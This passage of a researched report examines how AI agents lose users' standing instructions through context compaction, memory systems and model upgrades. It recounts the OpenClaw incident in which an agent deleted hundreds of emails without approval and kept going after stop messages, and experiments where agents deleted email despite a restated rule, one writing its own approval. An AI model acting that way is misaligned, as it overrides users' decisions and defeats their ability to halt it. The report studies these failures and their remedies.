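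The proposed Digital Fairness Act is the only one of these laws that fits the complaint itself, which is that the user made a decision and the company tried eleven times to reverse it. Under the Act, a regulator would not need to ask whether the app is a platform, who owns it or where the data goes. The company's best defence would be that the assistant had changed so much between updates that each screen was a new offer.

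### When something has really changed

A strict limit on asking again can keep people from learning about improvements they would want. Suppose a user refused an assistant in January because it sent photos to a server, and in May the company moves all the processing to the phone. If the company can't ask again for a year, the user may never hear about the change, even if they would now welcome the feature. People lose more when the product has improved a lot since they refused.

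The existing limits are less rigid than this objection implies, because they restrict requests for consent, not information. The company can describe the change in its release notes, or next to the switch in the settings, without prompting everyone who refused. The European limit also applies only to requests for the same purpose, so a company may ask for consent to a new one.

Few people read release notes, so some will still miss a feature they would have liked. That loss is small, since they can turn the feature on whenever they discover it. Someone who accidentally accepts at the eleventh prompt may not notice for months, and turning the feature off will not retrieve the photos it has already sent. The harder problem is who decides whether a change is big enough to justify asking again. The company knows the product best but gains from every "yes", so the draft European guidelines are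 right to treat a slightly altered request as the same request.

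## How an agent loses an instruction when its conversation is summarised

An AI agent can lose a user's opt-out during a task, without any update or decision by its maker. An instruction such as "Show me the draft before you send any email" may exist only as a sentence in the conversation. If compaction summarises the conversation and leaves that sentence out, the model continues the task without the rule.

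### How compaction works

Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Context windows range from roughly a hundred thousand tokens to a million. A user who types only two sentences can still fill the window by asking the agent to read a large inbox.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the process in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers:

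1. The software counts the tokens in the conversation. Compaction starts when the count passes a threshold set somewhat below the model's limit.
2. The software sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt that tells it to write a summary.
3. The summary replaces the conversation. From then on, the model reads only the summary and whatever follows it.
4. When the window fills again, the software repeats the process. The model now summarises a text that includes its previous summary, so a detail missing from the first summary is usually missing from the second.

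Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, three similar agents, also rely on summaries. Claude Code first tries steps that need less computation, such as compressing large tool results. Some other software keeps only the latest messages, without writing a summary.

Agents often save the full transcript on disk, so the user's sentence may still exist after the model has stopped reading it, like an old setting that stays in a file after an update removes the code that used it. Making a new summary from the transcript for every user message would be slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that each 100,000-token summary by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

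### Why the task survives better than the rules

The model has to write a short summary before anyone knows which details will matter later. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summarising shrank conversations of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to about a page of text.

The prompts for these summaries focus on the work. The one in Anthropic's documentation gives continuity as the purpose and lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." as useful content, but doesn't mention the user's rules. The prompt used by OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a section for constraints and preferences. The summarising prompt that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used with OpenCode in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* includes them as an item on a list. Models still dropped many rules with either of these last two prompts.

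Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule such as "don't delete anything until I approve", but it needs the rule to do the task correctly. The agent can also recover many other details that the summary omits. It can find a file's name by listing the folder again, but nothing in an inbox will show that the user wanted to approve each deletion.

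### The deleted emails of February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same procedure had worked on a small test inbox. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the conversation is summarised, and the agent lost the instruction.

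The agent began deleting old emails in bulk. Yue's screenshots show that she sent it four messages, one a minute. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down.

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for her approval. It replied that it did, that it had violated the rule, and that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent could have given this answer even if the summary had dropped the rule, because Yue's question had just restated it. The agent then wrote the rule into its long-term memory file, which compaction does not touch.

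Yue's diagnosis is the only evidence that compaction caused the deletions, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

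Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, other users told her that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is the single word "stop". All the messages in her screenshots were longer.

### The same failure in an experiment

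Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and a tool for deleting them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The user asked it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to".

The software compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, using the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. A script then sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion. In a second version, the first message after compaction also repeated the rule.

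| Situation | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction, all sessions | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, summary had dropped the rule | 28 of 75 |
| After compaction, summary had kept the rule | 2 of 25 |
| After compaction, next message restated the rule | 13 of 100 |

The agent followed the rule until the conversation was summarised. The rule survived in 5 of the 20 summaries, and nearly all the later deletions came in sessions where the summary had dropped it. The exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 separate summaries, because the researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of the 20 summaries five times with different wording.

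A summary can also change the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent deleted ten emails.

### How often a rule survives one summary

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, which they call side constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form." They put each instruction at the start of long conversations involving chat, tasks with tools, or online research. A language model then judged whether the summary of each conversation still contained the instruction. Its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 summaries the human checked.

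On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model that wrote summaries in this test, kept about half of the instructions, while the other methods averaged about 6%. Two of those methods don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns of the conversation, and the other deletes less informative words. Both lost practically every instruction. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in research sessions but only 7% in chats.

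The researchers also collected 126 instructions from reports and requests that people had written on GitHub, along with the work that coding agents had done in response. No method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, more than in the planted tests, because the agents sometimes repeated an instruction while they worked.

Several factors changed the odds:

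- **Length.** In tasks with tools, up to about 90% of the instructions survived when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long. The share fell as conversations grew, while the summaries stayed about the same length.
- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% survived if they came at the start of a 100,000-token conversation, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. The researchers' explanation is that the summarising prompt comes last, so a late instruction is close to it.
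- **Wording.** In the same setting, adding "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 24% to 38%. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and using both phrases gave 37%.
- **Repetition.** Stating a rule in up to about ten places helped considerably. Beyond thirty, further repetition made almost no difference.

The effect of position makes standing instructions more likely to be lost, because people naturally give them at the start. Users can improve a rule's chances of surviving by repeating it late in the session, but they would have to know that a compaction was coming.

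### What happens after many summaries

Salle and colleagues tested larger commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced. They asked agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After every compaction, another model checked which rules the summary still stated.

On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 after the tenth. The second figure is surprisingly low compared with a simple model in which each rule has a two-thirds chance of surviving each summary, regardless of what happened before, and never returns once lost. In that model, the expected number of missing rules after *n* summaries is 3 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ), which is 1 after the first summary and about 2.95 after the tenth.

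| Summary | Missing rules, measured | Missing rules, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.95 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

The simple model fits the first summary well but predicts that almost no rules remain after the tenth, when about one actually did. To match the measured averages, a rule that survived the first summary would need roughly a 93% chance of surviving each of the next nine. Rules therefore seem most likely to be lost in the first summary. A rule that survives it becomes a line in a short text, so it is more likely to be kept in the next summary.

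Differences between models may also explain part of the gap. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. If some models lose most rules immediately and others keep most of them for a long time, the average number dropped across all models will rise quickly at first and then slowly.

The models also compacted at different rates. In runs with the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times on average and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The later averages therefore probably give more weight to models that lose more rules. This weighting would raise the measured losses, so it can't explain why they are lower than the simple model predicts.

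Developers could easily miss these losses because an agent can finish a task just as well after losing the user's instructions on how to do it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the researchers found no relationship between the number of compactions and the task score.

### Prohibitions in real sessions

Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with a coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened, and to check whether the next summary preserved them. By this measure, 81% survived. With a second, stricter model, the figure was about 75%.

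Both figures are far above the 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. The programmers used Claude Code with different models, and more than a third of their instructions described features to build, a kind of instruction that summaries rarely lose. The judge also counted an instruction as kept if the summary clearly implied it without stating it. Neither percentage is a good estimate for every user, because whether an instruction survives depends heavily on the model, the session and the kind of instruction.

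Summaries lost 6% of the feature requests, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. For example, "add a search box" would be a feature request, "pause for review between phases" would be an instruction about how to work, and "don't touch the login page" would be a limit. An opt-out given to an agent will usually be an instruction about how to work or a limit, and summaries lost both about six times as often as feature requests. These two groups were small, with only 39 instructions about how to work, but the second judge also found much higher losses for both.

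### From a missing rule to a broken one

Dropping a rule from a summary is a retention failure. The agent might then break the rule, but it may never have reason to do what the user forbade.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested models by stating a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then adding ordinary work and finally a request that the rule prohibited. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in the full conversation. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. When the rule was never stated, they did what it would have prohibited in 47% of cases.

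Three models then judged 81 of the compacted sessions by majority vote. They found no violations in the 18 where the rule had survived, and violations in 40% of the 63 where it had not. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. Tightening the summary limit from 300 words to 15 cut the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

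Chen also had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them. A user who chooses a careful model may get little protection if the software uses another model to write the summaries.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Personal opt-outs are more like the spending limit. A model has no general reason to hold back an ordinary email, so once the user's instruction is gone, nothing else is likely to stop the model from sending it.

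Salle and colleagues found a weaker link between dropping a rule from the summary and breaking it. In the programming task, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could easily be chance. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), which is also inconclusive. These results are compatible with Chen's, because each of Chen's tests ended with a request that the rule prohibited, while many rules in ordinary work never come up again. Yue's case was closer to Chen's tests, since the task left after compaction was sorting emails for deletion.

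#### Separating the two failures

Wang and colleagues have a measure for how much of a rule's effect on behaviour survives compaction. They give a model two possible responses, one of which follows the rule, and count how often it chooses that one. A model will sometimes choose it without having seen the rule, so they subtract those lucky choices:

effective retention = (*C* − *N*) / (*R* − *N*)

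*C* is the share of compliant choices after compaction, *N* is the share with the full conversation but no rule, and *R* is the share when the rule comes directly after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b on tasks with tools, using Anthropic's prompt, the result is (58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1), or 23.8%. The model made compliant choices 46.1% of the time without any rule, so the 58.5% after compaction is a gain of only 12.4 percentage points.

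The same model complied 65.1% of the time when it read the full conversation, with the rule at the start and no compaction. Retention was perfect, so all the failures were failures of compliance. The same formula gives the uncompacted conversation a score of 36%. Some of the poor behaviour after compaction would therefore have happened anyway, because the rule was a hundred thousand tokens away.

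Agents in the inbox experiment also disobeyed the instruction when they still had it. In 13 sessions, the agent deleted email even though the researchers had restated the rule in the message it had just received. One agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. Another asked the user for confirmation while already using the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

People can also blame compaction for violations that happened before it. In Salle and colleagues' programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of those it did so before the first summary.

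### Keeping rules out of the summary

The easiest remedy is a better summarising prompt. Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's prompt with a request to preserve every lasting instruction. The share of instructions retained in chats rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, so most were still lost.

Their more effective solution stores the rules separately. A small language model, the *constraint extractor*, reads each user message as it arrives and looks for instructions that should still apply several turns later. It adds these to a list, which the software attaches to the end of the summary after each compaction. This kept 90% to 95% of the instructions in the three kinds of conversation and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading all the user's messages in a 100,000-token chat took at most about 13 seconds.

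The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", though it kept 88% of them. A harder problem is deciding which instructions are meant to last. The planted instructions in the main test began with "For the rest of this session", which makes their scope clear. The extractor is instructed to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. It could therefore skip "don't action until I tell you to", which Yue attached to one job.

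The list also needs a way to drop instructions that the user has withdrawn. Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds new instructions and avoids duplicates, but not how it removes old ones. If Yue later told the agent to delete newsletters without asking, the context might contain both instructions, and the model would have to infer which one was current.

Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, is similar. The software copies each rule word for word into a protected store, puts it back into the context after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just part of the conversation. The method works only for rules that the software can extract as a quotable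 sentence, so it misses preferences the user has only implied.

Chen's zero violations and the inbox experiment's 13 failures are hard to compare, because the tests placed different demands on the agent. In both, the agent received the rule again after compaction. Chen's agent then had to take only one action, soon after reading the rule. In the inbox experiment, the agent worked through hundreds of emails with a delete tool that required no approval, and a single lapse made the session count as a failure. Restoring the rule cut these failures by more than half. Preventing the rest would take a permission rule outside the model that blocks the delete tool until the user approves.

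## What long-term memory does to opt-outs and deletion requests

An agent can save a rule in long-term memory, as OpenClaw did after it deleted Summer Yue's emails. This protects the rule from compaction, but the agent can still lose it because memory software often rewrites old entries and usually gives the model only a few of them at a time. A fact can also stay in memory after a user has asked the agent to forget it.

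### How a message becomes a memory

Many agents use a separate program, called a memory layer, to manage what they store. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe the process in programs such as mem0, an open-source memory layer:

1. When new messages arrive, the software searches its store for related memories. It compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
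2. The software gives a language model the new messages, a few recent ones and the memories it found.
3. The model writes new memories, such as a fact about the user, a correction to an older fact or a summary of the session.
4. The software stores each new memory with its embedding, so that later searches can find it.

Because the model reads old memories while it writes new ones, a detail can pass from a message into a summary and from there into a profile of the user. In one test, a small model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. When the user later makes a request, the software searches the stored memories again and puts the closest matches in the model's context window.

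Deleting a memory removes its entry or hides it from searches, but the text may remain in a backup or in another memory. Ameur and colleagues read mem0's code and found that it copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of agent memory: memory that software retrieves from a store, memory that the agent writes and searches with its own commands, and memory that stays in the context window in compressed form.

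### Saved preferences that agents don't follow

Users can save some preferences directly, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes," an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Other preferences enter memory only if the model records them, and it can record them incorrectly. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant made a suggestion and the user changed the subject by asking when their passport expired. LangMem, another memory layer, stored the suggestion as the user's preference, creating an override the user had never chosen.

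Agents also rarely ask about preferences they will need later. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on tasks that depended on a preference the user hadn't stated but the agent could have asked about in an earlier session. The agents scored at least 62 points lower than a version that received the preference. Prompting them to ask closed little of the gap.

A correctly saved rule may not reach the model. Suppose the memory contains "Show me the draft before you send any email", and the user asks the agent to tell a supplier that the price is fine. A search for related memories may rank the rule below notes about the supplier, earlier prices and the user's budget. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* includes a similar failure. When the user asked about returning four scarves, the information the agent needed was saved in memory, but none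 of it was among the five memories retrieved.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a failure with a different cause. A helper agent tried to open a file of saved procedures, but the software rejected the file's address. The helper then read only the user's profile, so the model that wrote the document received information about the user's values and work style, but not the title prefix and section name the document needed.

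Even when the right memory is in the context window, the model may not use it. In the pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents with tools had the correct fact in context but failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time. *MemoSync* (2026) gives the example of an agent that received a programmer's rule that payment amounts must be in whole cents, then charged a $12.50 order as 12.5 instead of 1250.

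The way software presents a memory can make an agent more likely to follow it. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), agents satisfied 10 of 19 remembered constraints when they received the memories in the usual form, and 18 of 19 when a header described the memories as standing instructions that "remain in force" and should be applied even if the request didn't mention them. On the hardest scenarios, the header raised the result from 8 of 19 to 15 of 19. A generic summary reached 12 of 18 on those scenarios, so the wording may explain only part of the gain. The header also brought no improvement on two other tests. It is still easy to add, and it suits opt-outs well because a request to send an email will rarely mention the user's rule against sending emails they haven't seen.

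An agent can also apply a memory too widely. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that agents applied one user's preferences to other people or to a shared decision. Agents' answers were also influenced by old preferences that the user had since changed. When a user asked for resources on Indian classical music, the agent found suitable ones but connected them to the user's earlier interest in Pacific Island music.

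### Asking an agent to forget

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three widely used assistants. Right after a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it mentioned the fact again. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and assured the user that it would not retain it, but later referred to the fact because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, the user could delete individual messages, but the assistant's replies still revealed what the deleted messages had contained.

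Ohrimenko also gave two small OpenAI models facts about fictional authors and asked them to forget 40 of these facts. gpt-5-nano correctly answered 89% of questions about the 40 facts before the requests and 95% afterwards, probably because each request repeated the fact, which put it closer to the question in the context window. gpt-4.1-nano dropped only from 75% to 70%. In both cases the software kept the whole conversation, so the models could at most ignore the facts.

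Memory layers could in principle do better, because they can delete entries. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems with 135 forget requests in 50 long, synthetic conversations. They ran each conversation twice, once with the requests and once with small talk in their place, because a system that had never stored a fact would otherwise seem to have forgotten it.

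The table gives their results with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. The last row is for a model that reads the whole conversation and has no separate memory.

| System | Recalled the fact when nobody asked it to forget | Honoured the request | Still recalled unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| Simple search over stored messages | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% |
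| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% |
| Whole conversation | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% |

In most of these systems, a deletion request leaves existing memories unchanged. The simple search system has no way to delete anything, so it saves "forget my address" as one more message. LightMem updates its memories only offline, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. LangMem does delete memories, but it also removed facts nobody had asked it to forget, such as a user's street address. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem kept 74.0% of the unrelated facts, so the result depends heavily on the model that manages the memory.

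Xie and colleagues also counted how many requests each system fully met. The best system met 2 of 135, and most met none. This measure is very strict, because a request fails if the system gets any related question wrong, including questions designed to trick it into revealing the fact. The percentages in the table better reflect what a user would notice, but they are still poor.

The systems were better at replacing a fact than at removing one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and no system scored above 30.5% on questions designed to draw it out. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether agents avoid outdated memories when they answer, but an agent can pass such a test while the old text is still in the store. So when a user withdraws a permission, the old permission may stay in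 memory, where a later search could find it.

### "Forget my diagnosis"

Suppose Nadia tells her agent that she has coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. In her next message, she asks it to show her every email draft before sending it. The agent writes a summary, a diet plan, a calendar note and a memory of the rule about drafts. A week later, Nadia asks where she can buy gluten-free bread. Then she tells the agent, "Forget my diagnosis." The table compares three ways to carry out this last request.

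| What exists | Delete the message | Delete matching entries | Delete everything derived from the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's message about the disease | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Summary: "Has coeliac disease, wants help with meals" | Remains | Gone | Gone |
| Diet plan without wheat, barley or rye | Remains | Probably remains, since it doesn't name the disease | Gone |
| Calendar note: "Gastroenterology, 12 May, antibody results" | Remains | Probably remains | Gone, if the software can also delete from the calendar |
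| Nadia's later question about bread | Remains | Probably remains | Remains, because she wrote it herself |
| Memory of the rule about drafts | Remains | Remains | Gone, because the model had read the diagnosis when it wrote this memory |

#### Deleting the message

Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as the code to an apartment door, in long conversations and let a model write memories from them. They then deleted the 35 messages that contained the secrets and gave an attacker every file, along with the encryption keys still in use. With ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered information about all 35 secrets, partly because the deleted text was still in unused parts of the database.

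A stronger method encrypts each message with its own key and destroys the key when the user deletes the message. The attacker still recovered information about 22 secrets, because the model had copied it into summaries and other memories. These copies contained the exact secret in 14 cases and revealed at least its topic in the other eight. Knowing that someone has a door code is harmless, but knowing the topic of Nadia's secret is enough to expose it.

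Memories can reveal a secret even if none of them states it. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations, along with other messages that implied each one. After they deleted the message that stated a secret and asked the assistant about it, the assistant still answered correctly in 17% to 77% of cases, depending on the memory system and the model. When given all the remaining relevant records, the same models recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets.

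#### Deleting matching entries

Zhang and colleagues then searched for 20 messages related to each request and let a model choose ten more to delete. After this, assistants revealed 4% to 33% of the secrets, but 39% to 76% were still recoverable from the remaining records. In ordinary use, Nadia would see something closer to the lower range, but the recoverable secrets matter if someone gains access to the store or asks a question that happens to retrieve the right records.

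A successful deletion has to break every combination of messages that implies the secret. On average, three well-chosen deletions would have been enough, but the search often failed to find the right messages. In one case, a user wanted the agent to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's finance chief. Four links implied this: who hired the firm, who owned it, whom the owner had married and what job that person held. Two messages supported each link. The search found one message for each of two links, and the model deleted both, but the second message for each link remained.

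A broader search finds more of these messages but also removes others that the user wants to keep. Ohrimenko tested this by varying how similar a message had to be before the software deleted it. At one setting, the model could still answer 9% of questions about the deleted facts, but its score on facts it should have kept fell from 100% to 86%. The search had to be so broad to delete as thoroughly as a method that tracks where each message came from that the score on facts it should have kept fell to 25.8%.

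#### Deleting everything derived

To track where information came from, a system needs a *provenance* record, which lists the texts the model read when it wrote each new one. If message 1 was in the context window when the model wrote message 4, and message 4 was there when it wrote message 8, deleting message 1 also deletes messages 4 and 8. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, follows these links automatically. In a test with short personal profiles, accuracy fell from 100% to 2.5% on deleted facts and stayed at 100% on the others.

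Ameur and colleagues apply the same idea to encryption. Their system, LinEra, computes each memory's key from the keys of everything the model read when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, even in old backups. The attacker recovered none of the 35 secrets. In a larger test with 71 secrets, the attacker recovered information about 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 with separate keys and none with LinEra.

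The drawback is that the user loses many unrelated memories. When Ameur and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the messages, LinEra erased 74.8% of the derived memories. A memory survives only if the user keeps every message it was derived from. If it depends on *n* messages and the user deletes a share *p* of all messages at random, its chance of survival is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The memories in this test depended on 167 messages on average, because the model had read whole sessions and earlier summaries. A memory that depends on exactly 167 messages has a 0.99¹⁶⁷, or about 19%, chance of survival.

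The loss is much smaller if the model reads only four messages at a time and no earlier memories. On two of the conversations, this change cut the share of erased memories from 64.4% to 3.9%. The software can also have the model rewrite the lost memories from the messages that remain. In the larger test, forgetting 1% of the messages lowered the system's question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the lost memories brought it back to 27.9.

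Rewriting could also restore Nadia's rule about drafts, because her original message about it still exists. If she had mentioned the diagnosis and the rule in the same message, her privacy request would have silently removed the rule too, and the agent could then have started sending emails she hadn't seen.

The diet plan is harder to deal with because a new plan, written without the diagnosis, might contain gluten. Nadia could tell the agent to avoid gluten without giving a reason, but that instruction, like her question about bread, hints at the disease. Ohrimenko suggests that the software list everything it is about to delete, explain why and ask the user to confirm. Nadia could then decide whether to keep the plan, and would notice that her rule about drafts was on the list.

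### What the assistants' documentation promises

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and the help pages from Microsoft and Google all describe ways to remove information an assistant has stored. None promises that telling the assistant to forget a fact will delete every copy.

| Assistant | What happens when the user turns memory off | How to remove one fact |
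|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats stay, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again | Delete the saved memory, the chat and any other source, such as a file |
| Claude | The user can pause memory, which keeps what it contains, or permanently reset it | Delete the memory, and also the chat if Claude is allowed to search past chats |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Turning off personalisation from chat history deletes what Copilot inferred from past chats | Delete the saved memory, then turn off personalisation from chat history or ask an administrator |
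| Gemini with connected Google apps | The user can turn personalisation off for one chat, but it is on again in the next | Delete every chat that contains the fact and disconnect any app that contains it |

ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, it reduces future references to the information but does not delete the source. If the assistant stops mentioning something, Nadia could easily assume it has been deleted.

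If a Microsoft 365 Copilot user turns personalisation from chat history off and then back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the memories it had deleted. Microsoft documents this, but someone who wanted to remove one fact and keep the feature could easily restore that fact by turning the feature back on.

Claude does not save health information to memory by default, so Nadia's diagnosis would not have been saved under that setting. If she had allowed sensitive topics and later turned the setting off, any sensitive topics already saved would have been removed. A diet plan that doesn't mention the disease might not count as sensitive.

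The same control can do different things in different versions of a product. Deleting a chat in Claude used to remove its contents from memory too, but in the current version, memories made from a deleted chat remain. Microsoft says that turning off memory in an earlier Copilot app made it "forget its memories", but that in the app released in August 2026, saved memories stay until the user deletes them. Someone who learned how the old control worked could now believe they have deleted information that is still stored.

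Moving to a new memory system can also lose preferences. When Anthropic moved users to Claude's current memory, it let them export the old one until 9 September 2026, so they could paste it into Claude and point out anything missing. That protected people who noticed the loss in time, but a user whose rule about drafts had disappeared might not find out until an email had gone out.

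## What happens to an override when the model is replaced

A saved instruction can have a different effect after the model is replaced, even though its wording is unchanged and it is still in the context window every time. The new model may not follow it the way the old one did. The settings page looks the same as before, so the user may notice only when the assistant starts behaving differently.

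Most people have little control over when their model is replaced. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), GPT-5.1 became ChatGPT's default in November 2025, and only paying subscribers could keep using its predecessor, GPT-5, for another three months. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with several older models. In August it moved everyone on the free and Go plans to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

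### An instruction that began to work

ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions, which the software gives to the model in every chat. Some people used them to ban em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with AI writing. ChatGPT kept using the dashes anyway, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* recounts. When GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when given this instruction (quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*).

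In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo acknowledged that custom instructions "didn't always work the way they should" and that a personality the user had defined could drift as a conversation went on. Simo promised that instructions would now "stick across multiple turns".

OpenAI illustrated the change with the instruction "Always respond with six words". When asked where to travel in the summer, GPT-5 suggested Japan in six words but then added several more sentences. GPT-5.1 Instant answered in exactly six words. OpenAI chose this example for a product launch, so it can't show how often either model follows the instruction. The announcement is stronger evidence of the past failures OpenAI admits than of the improvement it promises.

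A new model can also surprise users by following their overrides more closely. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results with Claude Opus 4.7, because it takes instructions literally where its predecessors read them loosely or skipped parts. Suppose a user wrote "Never use lists" because an old model turned every answer into bullet points. The old model then complied most of the time but still numbered the steps of a recipe, which suited the user. A more literal model writes the recipe as one long paragraph, which the user didn't want.

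### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* measures these with the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = Pr(new model wrong | old model right)

Suppose an old model follows an instruction in 80 of 100 test tasks and its successor in 85. The new model might fail in 8 of the 80 tasks that used to work and succeed in 13 of the 20 that didn't. The success rate rises by five percentage points, but the new model is worse for anyone who relies on one of the eight tasks that stopped working. The negative flip rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

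Companies usually announce average results for a new model. In OpenAI's internal test, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with the outgoing model, Help Net Security reports. That is a large improvement, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular instruction still works. It is also hard to predict which individual cases will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions, maths and programming, and found no signal that predicts regressions in all three.

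### Gains and losses in the same upgrade

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured gains and losses separately for three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They used 900 public test items (500 knowledge questions, 100 hard maths problems and 300 tasks with instructions that a program can check). They gave each item to each model 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers, and changed only the model's name in the request. They needed to repeat each item because a model can follow an instruction in one answer and break it in the next.

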